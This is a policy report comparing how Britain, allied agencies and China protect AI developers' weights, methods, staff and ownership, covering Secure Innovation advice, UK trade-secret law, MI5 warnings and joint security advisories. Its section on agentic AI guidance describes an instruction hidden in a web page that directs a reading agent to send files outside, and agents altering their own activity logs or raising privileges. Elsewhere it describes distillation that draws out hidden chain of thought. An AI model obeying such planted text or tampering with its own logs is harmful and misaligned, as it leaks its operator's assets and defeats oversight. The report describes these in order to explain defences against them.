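# How the United Kingdom, allied states and China protect their own AI developers

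## What states are protecting, and the means they have

Governments have long protected arms makers and chip factories from foreign spies. They now also protect AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. A few of these developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their home states regard them as both espionage targets and national assets.

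The methods differ widely. Britain relies on advice, testing and voluntary agreements. Japan vets people before they handle protected government information. South Korea and Taiwan list sensitive technologies and punish their theft more heavily. The European Union assesses risks and leaves most of the action to its member states. China controls technology exports, company sales and some AI staff's travel abroad. This comparison excludes American policy but includes American companies, because one owns Britain's leading laboratory and another bought a Chinese-founded start-up before Beijing made it undo the deal.

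### Four things a developer can lose

The most obvious asset to protect is the model itself. Training adjusts the model weights, a very large set of numbers that hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A file that large is awkward to smuggle out, and a developer can keep it on a few guarded servers. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry, lists model theft first among the things a successful attack could involve. It also lists sabotage, in which an intruder might change how a system behaves or put it out of service.

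Unpublished methods are smaller and harder to guard. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make models better, or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A valuable method may fit into a few sentences, and experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

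Stolen weights and stolen methods also offer different benefits. A thief who copies weights gets a working model immediately, but only that model. A stolen method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every later model. How long a method remains an advantage varies widely, since rivals may discover it independently within weeks.

Data includes both the material a developer uses to train its models and the records of customers' use. A carefully selected training set can reveal some of the method used to select it. Customer records may show a foreign state what companies and officials have been asking the models.

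Much of the rest is unwritten experience, which researchers can take across borders without stealing anything. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral in 2023, according to Asplund in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*. Yang Zhilin, a co-founder of Moonshot, had worked at Meta and Google, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

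### Six routes out

Outsiders can break into a developer's computers or premises, and insiders can carry material out. Rivals can hire its staff. A foreign company can buy the developer, or the developer can move abroad. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

| Route | What leaves | What can close it | What stays open |
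|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Weights, data, written methods | Computer and building security, with state help against the best attackers | Whatever staff know and say |
| Insiders | Weights, data, methods | Vetting, dividing up knowledge, criminal law | Careless talk; staff who turn after passing the checks |
| Recruitment | People and what they remember | Control of movement; in part, legal duties on former staff | Staff who are already abroad |
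| Takeover | The whole company | State review of foreign purchases | What the buyer learned before the state stepped in |
| Relocation | The company, bit by bit | Export permission, control of capital and travel | Founders who start again elsewhere |
| Distillation | A model's abilities, through its answers | Checks on customers, watching for suspicious questions | Buyers who look like ordinary customers |

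Computer security is most effective against intrusion, and a company can manage much of it alone. RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 distinct methods of attack and sets out five levels of security. Its findings appear in *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The 2026 study extended the list to 44 methods. Five of the six additions concern what people say or show: former employees, conversation that draws out secrets, surveillance from both outside and inside the organisation, and reading over someone's shoulder.

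Each of the five security levels corresponds to a grade of attacker. The weakest is one person with several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is an operation with roughly 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion, which the most capable states reserve for their top priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that a company can probably reach the third level and still look like a normal company. The top two levels require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, which gives developers a practical reason to want the state involved. The ratings rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts rather than on records of actual thefts.

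Those specialists feared spying through people most. They rated former employees as a risk that even the weakest attacker could exploit, because success depends more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. Vetting may catch a job candidate planted by a foreign service. Dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method limits what any one of them can sell. Neither measure stops a researcher from accepting a better salary in another country. The law can forbid that researcher to take documents, but restricting the use of what they remember is much harder.

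The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, moved abroad and was then bought by a foreign company. The start-up, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in May 2025, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By August 2026, Manus was telling some users that it would delete the data they had created since the takeover, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

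So moving to Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. However, the order could not undo everything. Meta can return shares and Manus can delete data, but Meta's engineers will keep whatever they learned in the intervening months.

Distillation differs from the other routes because the copier needs no access to anything secret. It can open an account, send a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so guarding the original model's weights does not prevent it. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that American officials accused Moonshot in July 2026 of doing this with a model from the American developer Anthropic, and that Moonshot denied that the performance of its K3 model came from distillation. The UK government lists defences against extraction through queries among the topics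 its research programme may explore.

Export law may not help against distillation either. Distillation works through a model's website, app or programming interface. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, but they would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through those channels, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

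Some developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, publish model weights that anyone can download, so those weights don't need protecting from theft. Governments can still protect these developers' methods, data and staff, and the companies themselves. Open models also limit what a thief gains from copying a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested leading models on cyber tasks and reported in July 2026 that two open Chinese models performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On that measure, which covers only one kind of task, stealing a closed frontier model's weights would put a thief roughly half a year ahead of the open models.

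### Who the developers are, and who owns them

Google DeepMind, in London, is Britain's leading AI laboratory. Google has owned it since 2014, so when British officials help protect it, they are protecting the property of Google's American parent, Alphabet, which makes its largest decisions in California. The British government deals with such companies largely by agreement. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

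Mistral is independent, but its investors come from Europe, Asia and the United States. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of around €21 billion, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round with PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists as investors the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, and the American firms BlackRock and a16z. European governments have a reason to care about the company beyond the fear of theft. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, and Europeans saw how easily a supplier's government could cut them off.

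Japan's developers include large groups, such as the telephone company NTT and the telecoms and investment group SoftBank, and younger firms, such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Former Google researchers helped found Sakana in Tokyo in 2023. South Korea's developers include the start-up Upstage, but large companies dominate, among them the internet company Naver, LG's research arm and SK Telecom. Taiwan matters less for its models than for its chips, especially those from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors.

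Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, explains that Liang Wenfeng launched the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company took no outside investors until 2026, when it raised two very large rounds. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, used Chinese company records to identify 31 partners in the second round. The internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most, and the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom also took part. The partners hold their stakes through an investment vehicle, and Liang owns 99 per cent of the firm that manages it, so he keeps control.

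Chinese media put DeepSeek's second funding round at about 105.5 billion yuan, with 27 per cent of it from state capital, and the company's value at about 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not confirmed these sums. On those figures, investors in the round bought about 17 per cent of the company, and the state's part of that was a little under 5 per cent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The state could not outvote Liang with a holding of that size, but Beijing can direct a company without owning shares in it.

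Alibaba, the online retail group that develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong and has shareholders around the world. Moonshot began with a structure common among Chinese technology firms, in which a Cayman Islands holding company sits above the Chinese business so that foreigners can invest and the shares can trade abroad. In 2026, closer official scrutiny of foreign capital pushed more companies to unwind such structures (Li, 2026, *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings*). Moonshot was one of them, dissolving its Cayman company (Seyfferth, 2026, *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*) before reportedly filing confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* links the restructuring to new action by Chinese regulators. The change should leave the top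 of the ownership chain under Chinese law, where officials can reach it more easily.

### From advice to control of movement

The least demanding means is advice, which a company can ignore, including the warnings that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave in 2026. Testing is more demanding because the developer has to give officials access to its systems. AISI evaluates models for dangerous abilities, and one of its teams attacks AI companies' internal monitors to see where they fail. A memorandum of understanding puts such cooperation in writing, normally without creating a legal duty.

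A security clearance is official permission to handle protected government information, given after background checks. A company can choose not to seek one, and an employee who needs one must disclose a good deal about their private life to the state. None of these four means can stop a sale or a move abroad.

The stronger means are compulsory. By listing a technology, a state can require approval before its know-how is transferred and set longer sentences for stealing it. Criminal penalties apply only after a loss, so they protect developers by deterring theft, and they deter only people the police can reach. Export controls apply earlier, requiring developers to get permission before know-how, software or data leaves the country. States can also restrict people's movement, as when Chinese AI staff need approval to travel.

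The order is only rough, because a company that depends on foreign customers may suffer more from having to get an export licence than from a criminal law it never expects to break.

These measures can be compared by whether they are binding, what they control, and what the developer and the state each get from them. An agreement that is legally voluntary may be hard to leave in practice for a company that wants government contracts. A measure may control weights, methods, data, people or ownership, and a strict rule about weights does little for a developer that publishes them. The developer may get warnings about threats, research, access to secret work, or nothing. Besides keeping a technology in the country, the state may learn early what new models can do or gain power over the company.

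China's order on Manus was binding and controlled who could own the company. Manus lost a sale worth more than $2 billion and got no obvious benefit. The Chinese state kept the technology from Meta, at least formally, and showed other founders that registering in Singapore would not free them to sell.

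## British security advice for technology companies

Secure Innovation is a British government campaign that encourages young technology companies to protect themselves against spies and thieves. Two agencies run it. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises on physical and personnel security, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer security. The campaign's main text is their booklet for founders, also called *Secure Innovation*, and they publish another version for early-stage investors. They describe the campaign as the British part of a wider one by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

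No law requires a founder to follow the advice, although the booklet does remind companies of some binding rules, such as export controls.

### The five parts of the advice

The opening part, "Know the threats", names three groups that might want a start-up's technology (foreign states, competitors and criminals) but sets no tasks. A state might use the technology to catch up with other countries, strengthen its armed forces or repress its own people.

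"Secure your environment" covers most of the groundwork. The founder should make one board member responsible for security, so that business decisions take it into account from the start. The company should then list the assets it could not survive without, which may include people and knowledge as well as products and premises, and assess the likelihood and potential damage of the threats to each. NPSA and NCSC accept that a small company cannot protect everything, so it should use this list to decide what to spend money on.

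The company then puts a barrier around each critical asset, either physical, such as a door with a swipe card, or virtual, such as a limit on who has administrator rights. Only trusted people who need the asset should get through. For computer security, the agencies recommend at least firewalls, antivirus software, strong passwords with a second login check, prompt updates, separate backups and a way to wipe lost phones. A start-up in a shared office should also work out which parts of the network it controls.

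An AI start-up's list of assets to protect would probably begin with its model weights, training data and unpublished methods. Barriers protect weights better than methods, which researchers can remember. NPSA and NCSC stress that locks and safes are pointless if the company hasn't checked the people who can open them. In one of their case studies, criminals tried in 2020 to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at a factory. The attempt failed because the employee reported it.

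"Secure your products", the shortest part of the advice, recommends that founders design security into a product from the beginning and decide which intellectual property to protect, how, and under which countries' laws. The advice covers emerging technology in general and does not cover distillation.

Under "Secure your partnerships", founders should ask why they are collaborating, with whom, what they will share and how they will protect it. They should investigate investors and suppliers before signing, and write protection for data and other assets into contracts. In the case study, a British engineering company accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor and agreed to train the investor's staff and reveal technology in return for part of the price. The company handed over the technology, but the sale never happened. Two years after the agreement, the investor was still blaming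 delays in getting its own government's approval. The British company had meanwhile lost its licence to make military equipment for Western countries, because of its links to the investor, and was close to insolvency. By contrast, Meta had already paid for Manus when Beijing ordered it to undo that deal.

The last part, "Secure your growth", covers travel, new markets, recruitment and emergencies. Before staff go abroad, the company should consider whether the trip adds risks and prepare for them. It should check whether it needs an export licence, which can be required for know-how as well as goods, and whether a foreign government could demand data stored in that government's country. It should also assume that someone will eventually breach its defences, and decide in advance whom to call and who will make the critical decisions.

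NPSA and NCSC advise companies to identify which jobs give access to critical assets and to check the people who fill them more thoroughly, including temporary and contract workers. The checks can cover identity, the right to work, education, past jobs, finances, criminal records and references. Managers should keep monitoring staff after hiring them, since conflicts at work or a change in working patterns may be an early sign of trouble. The agencies cite an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years, resigned, copied company files to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Officers stopped him before he boarded. The agencies think good monitoring could have detected his travel and copying earlier.

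The case studies show that the dangers are real, but they aren't evidence that companies which follow the advice lose fewer secrets.

### The subsidised security review

Many small companies have followed very little of this advice. *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, the UK government's July 2025 announcement of a security review scheme, cites NPSA figures showing that 39 per cent of companies had only one security measure in place and 55 per cent did not screen new staff. The scheme pays most of the cost of a professional security review.

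A British AI start-up with 40 employees meets the size requirement for a security review, which is fewer than 250 staff. It also meets the sector requirement, because AI is one of the 17 sensitive areas of the economy covered by the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers examine investments for security risks. According to *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, from the state innovation agency Innovate UK, the company must also be trading in the UK, stay under a limit on small subsidies (£315,000 over three years in most of the country) and be willing to put time, and possibly money, into its security. Innovate UK gives places to eligible applicants in the order they apply.

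Once it has a place, the start-up chooses a reviewer from an approved list. Reviewers hold a recognised security qualification and have trained on a framework that NPSA and NCSC wrote. After the company does some preparatory work, the reviewer visits and assesses six subjects: governance, security culture, risk management, computer security, suppliers and partners, and incident handling. The reviewer writes a report with recommendations, which the company checks and signs off. Six months later, the reviewer follows up with the company to see what has improved.

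The review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500 and the government £2,500. The company also receives a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the NCSC recommends as the minimum standard of computer security. At the level the voucher covers, the company assesses itself and an independent body verifies the answers.

The £3,000 does not cover improvements or penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems to find weak points. Innovate UK issues no certificate or logo, because nobody audits whether the company has acted on the recommendations. The start-up gets a cheap expert opinion and may mention the review to investors and customers. Selected people at the business department, Innovate UK, NPSA and NCSC can see the report, so the state learns about weak points in companies it would otherwise know little about.

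The first round offered 500 places and was due to run until March 2026, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025). The current round offers more than 300 and closes on 31 January 2027, and the government plans to support up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. If companies fill all 1,000 places, the public share of the reviews will come to £2.5 million. Innovate UK's description of the scheme does not give the number of completed reviews or how many were for AI companies.

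There is also little evidence of results. After a pilot in 2023, 98 per cent of participants said they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and 98 per cent promised further action. But in the same announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, gave 98 per cent as the share of businesses that lack this knowledge. He may have been describing businesses before their reviews, or one of the figures may be wrong. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* collects favourable comments from later participants, some of whom had applied to reassure customers and investors. It is promotional and includes no numbers. The follow-up visits could provide better evidence, since they record what companies did rather than how they felt. Innovate UK lists assessing changes in behaviour among its reasons for sharing the data.

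### MI5's warnings in autumn 2026

MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, used his annual speech on 13 October 2026 to tell technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors" and to sort out their computer security (Koopman, 2026, *Expect to be spied on*). He gave a similar warning in 2023, when he said that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or attempt to get access to sensitive British technology through investment (City AM, *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*). The booklet's advice on checking investors addresses this risk.

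Start-ups were a small part of the 2026 speech. Much of what McCallum said about AI concerned its misuse, and his greatest worry was that terrorists might develop biological weapons with it, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Its job is to assess threats from AI, not to protect the companies that build it.

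Two weeks before the speech, on 30 September, MI5 had issued a much more specific warning. It said that the China General Technology Research Institute, a research funder, existed mainly to pay for academic work that improves the spying abilities of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, computer security and hiding secret messages. This was the first such alert MI5 had published independently, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and accused British intelligence of undermining research cooperation. AsiaOne does not report the intelligence behind MI5's conclusion.

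MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, and some may not have known where the money came from. But Jarvis told universities to "end all arrangements" with the institute, as ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported.

The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Stan (2026), in *Imaginary and purely fabricated*, explains that MI5 pointed them to the offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service and obtaining a material benefit from one. A person can commit the first offence if they ought reasonably to know that their work is likely to help such a service. An academic who took the institute's money before the alert could plausibly plead ignorance, but that will be much harder now. MI5 cannot order a university to drop a partner, but its advice can make it legally dangerous to continue.

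### Trade secrets and foreign powers

The law most relevant to a developer's secrets is section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*, in force since 20 December 2023. It makes it an offence to obtain, copy, record, keep, disclose or give access to a trade secret without permission. The person must know, or ought reasonably to know, that they lack permission, and must be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, a fine or both. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person knew, or ought to have known, that the conduct was prejudicial to the country's safety or interests, as they do for the separate offence of obtaining or disclosing protected information, which carries up to life imprisonment.

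Information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret. Specialists in the field must not generally know it or have access to it. It must have actual or potential commercial value that would fall if they knew it or had access to it. And it must be something its owner could reasonably be expected to protect.

The weights of a closed model should easily pass the tests, but published weights would fail the first. Unpublished methods can also qualify. According to the official *Explanatory Notes* to the Act, potential value can include an idea in the early stages of development. In one of their examples, an employee discloses a secret about sensitive AI technology, known to only a few colleagues, to someone working for a foreign power, and both people commit the offence.

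The Act protects a company's secret even if the company did not guard it. Following the NPSA and NCSC advice would still help a prosecution, since employment contracts and access records can show who took what and whether they had permission.

The offence covers conduct entirely outside the UK only if the secret is in the possession or under the control of a UK person, which includes any company incorporated in Britain. A British subsidiary of an American group, such as Google DeepMind, therefore counts. If only the parent company in California held a secret, the offence would not cover its theft there.

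This offence requires a link to a foreign power, which excludes many cases. A researcher who takes a method to a private foreign rival, with no government involved and no intention of helping one, does not commit it, though they may be breaking a contract or another law. Even where a government is involved, it may work through a company that hides the connection.

Parliament partly addressed that difficulty in 2026. Ministers can now designate a body if they reasonably believe it has been involved in hostile activity linked to a foreign power and consider designation necessary to protect the country. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain that the trade secrets offence would then also cover people who act for that body or intend to benefit it. Prosecutors could rely on a thief's link to a designated company without having to prove that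 the thief was working for the government behind it. The first designations, on 13 July 2026, included Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to the Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026).

Recent charges under the 2023 Act have involved other offences. The Metropolitan Police's *Man charged with National Security Act offences* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 31-year-old man in September 2026 with assisting a foreign intelligence service. Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act* (2026) reports that police charged a member of the Royal Navy the following month with obtaining protected information and preparing to disclose it. Neither case tests how a court would treat an AI method. Prosecutors would have to show that specialists did not generally know the method at the time, which could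 be difficult in a field where rivals sometimes find the same idea within weeks.

### Where this leaves a frontier developer

The government defends the voluntary approach as a division of labour. In the UK government's *Security ministers speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said the state's role is to set the standard, share intelligence and provide guidance, but it cannot make each company's decisions for it. The voluntary approach lets a small firm spend its limited money on the few things that matter most to it. Founders may also be franker with a reviewer who has no power to punish them.

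A company and the state lose different things when technology is stolen. NPSA and NCSC appeal mainly to founders' self-interest, telling them that good security attracts investors and customers. But if a foreign army benefits from stolen technology, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A founder with six months' money left could sensibly spend less on security than would be best for the country, and nothing in the Secure Innovation guidance would prevent it.

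The other problem is that Google DeepMind, which employs thousands of people, is too large to use the subsidised reviews and would gain little from advice to turn on a firewall. The booklet's basic measures should prevent careless losses and stop many ordinary criminals, but they fall far short of what RAND's specialists thought a developer would need against the most capable states.

Companies of any size can use the Economic Security Advisory Service, which the business department leads. It brings together guidance from NPSA, NCSC and the Intellectual Property Office, and arranges meetings between companies and officials. The NCSC also has resources labelled "frontier AI", but these help organisations defend themselves against attacks that use AI, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* explains. A separate government research programme covers protecting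 model weights. NPSA and NCSC may also help the largest laboratories privately, and would have good reason not to advertise it.

The clearest gap in the published advice is government-standard vetting, which RAND's top two security levels require. The booklet lists national security vetting as a possible check, but only for people who need access to classified government material. That leaves out researchers who can copy a frontier model's weights, because their work doesn't require classified material.

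## Joint advisories by allied security agencies

A joint advisory is a warning or piece of advice that several security agencies, often from different countries, publish together, and it creates no legal duty. Britain's NCSC regularly signs them with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries. Some advisories offer general security advice to businesses, some give engineers technical guidance, and others publicly accuse a hostile state or company.

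One agency normally leads, and the others add their names, which they call "co-sealing". For example, guidance on risks in the AI supply chain began as an Australian publication. In March 2026 the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), issued an expanded version with seven foreign agencies as co-sealers. It is hard to tell from a seal how much an agency wrote. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published two months later, describes all six agencies behind it as co-authors, but the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), announced that it was joining the Australians and listed the others as co-sealing.

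The agencies publish advisories on their websites and mark many of them as free to share. America's civilian cyber security agency, CISA (2026), also e-mailed its subscribers about the May guidance. Industry bodies forward the documents to their members, sometimes well beyond the companies concerned. In September 2026 WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed on to water companies an advisory about the copying of frontier models. Developers are not legally required to follow the advisories, and the disclaimer in the May guidance rejects liability for any loss, including losses to developers that follow it.

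### Secure Innovation in five countries

The Secure Innovation advice for start-ups was British until 28 October 2024, when the Five Eyes launched it as a shared campaign. A year earlier, the heads of the five countries' domestic security agencies had met publicly and announced five principles for protecting technology companies (ODNI, *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups*, 2024). Each country then based its own guidance on those principles, according to New Zealand's version. Canada's launch also addressed researchers and investors (Government of Canada, *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies*, 2024).

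A start-up with offices in London and Toronto therefore gets similar advice in both cities. The campaign could also make it harder for a suspect investor to find unprepared founders by moving from one ally to the next. But the five countries share only the principles. Each has its own laws on exports and foreign investment, and the advice can't make those laws stricter.

### Technical guidance from 2023 to 2026

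The technical series began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Britain's NCSC led the drafting, and 23 agencies endorsed the guidelines, according to NCSC NZ's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023). The agencies came from 18 countries, including France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, and their central idea is that the developer should build in security from the start. Britain's NCSC aimed them mainly at providers whose products use a hosted model, a much larger group than the companies that train frontier models.

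The next document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. The NSA's new AI Security Center published it on 15 April 2024 with agencies from all five partners (CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024)). Its measures include strict access controls, audits, penetration tests and the protection of model weights, according to SecurityWeek. Protecting the weights matters to a developer that lets a customer run a closed model on the customer's own servers, because a thief could then copy them without attacking the developer.

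American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies next published *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025, which Alston & Bird (2025) summarise as covering three main risks. A developer may take in bad data from an outside supplier. An attacker may alter the data, for instance by planting false examples where a developer will collect them. The data a system processes in use may also gradually diverge from its training data, which can make the system less accurate even without an attack. The guidance also covers theft.

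Several later documents offer less to developers. Guidance from December 2025 on AI in industrial control systems is mainly for the operators of industrial equipment. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that frontier AI would soon make hackers much more capable and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). They were worried about misuse of the models, not theft. In October 2026 American agencies did address frontier developers directly, with voluntary guidance on keeping models inside closed computing environments during testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

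### What the guidance on AI agents would protect

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, May 2026) is about AI agents, which use a model to plan and take actions with little human supervision. Most of its readers will be organisations that install agents, and it has no section on storing model weights or on distillation, but it is still useful to a developer whose own staff work with agents. The agencies warn that an attacker who takes over an agent can use it like a corrupt employee, copying data and switching off defences with access that looks legitimate.

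A developer may give an agent access to its code and some of its servers. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a web page, telling any agent that reads it to send files to an outside address. The agencies recommend filters that look for such instructions, and agents that take into account how far they can trust a source. Filters will miss some attacks, so the agent should also have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that fixes bugs in a website does not need to read model weights. The agent's passwords and keys should expire when the job ends, which limits their use if stolen.

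If the agent reaches something valuable, the developer can still stop it sending the files out. The agencies recommend using software that is adjusted to how agents behave and detects data leaving the organisation. They also recommend human approval for risky steps such as sending data outside the network. They also say agents should not be able to alter the logs of their own activity, and a person should review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead.

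Other measures make it harder to insert a false agent into the system. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system should refuse any agent missing from an approved register. Before important actions, an agent should have to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code, which guards against sabotage. Developers should approve outside tools before agents use them, and no agent should be able to increase its own privileges.

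All of this protects weights, data and written methods from one kind of intruder, but not what staff carry in their heads.

The agencies' broadest recommendation, that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, would be the hardest for a frontier developer to accept. The code for its next model is among the most sensitive things it owns, so it would have to keep agents out of much of its own research. If it relied on the agencies' detailed measures instead, it couldn't be sure they were adequate because, as the agencies concede, weaknesses in current testing can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

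### From a British code to a European standard

General advice is hard to check because two organisations can both say they build in security from the start and mean quite different things. A standard breaks the advice into separate requirements that a customer can put in a contract and an auditor can check one by one.

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025 and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which is based in France. In April, ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification that divides 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British code and the 2023 guidelines.

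National standards bodies then adopted it. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026. Advice that British officials helped write is now a national standard in EU countries, although Britain has left the EU.

The standard remains voluntary. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't link it to any directive or regulation, so a developer that meets the standard can't assume that doing so satisfies any EU law. As the title indicates, the requirements are also a baseline for AI systems in general, so a frontier developer could satisfy them all and still fall far short of RAND's top security levels.

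Evidence that developers follow any of this advice is indirect. RAND thinks that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower security levels, because those resemble good industry practice, but this is an informed guess about RAND's own list of measures. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that contributed to the 2023 guidelines. Their involvement makes it more likely that large developers found the advice workable, but some of the advice may describe what they were already doing. Audits against the European standard could provide better evidence if customers start to ask for them.

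### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had done this since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges with American models, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as CyberScoop reported. They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

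Developers raised the problem first. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In February the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which describes how copiers try to extract a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Copiers want this text because they can use it to train their own models to reason in the same way. Companies usually hide most of it from users, so copiers look for questions that will draw it out.

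The advisory lists which model each Chinese company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A developer could search its own customer records for similar patterns. Publicity alone may not change the copiers' behaviour. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that Washington's plans against distillation would frighten Chinese laboratories. The advisory also puts a detailed accusation on record, which the American government could use to justify sanctions.

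China objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its Ministry of Commerce had already responded to the accusation that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both claims can be true, because developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The two governments disagree about whether Chinese companies took the answers of American models without permission. The advisory's details about disguised requests are relevant to that dispute, because a customer with permission would have little reason to disguise its requests.

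### Who signed what

No allied agency signed the September advisory.

| Date | Subject | Lead | Countries whose agencies signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Secure development | United Kingdom | 18 countries |
| April 2024 | Deployment | United States | All Five Eyes |
| May 2025 | Data security | United States | Five Eyes except Canada |
| March 2026 | AI supply chain | Australia | Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
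| May 2026 | AI agents | Australia | All Five Eyes |
| September 2026 | Distillation by Chinese companies | United States | United States only |

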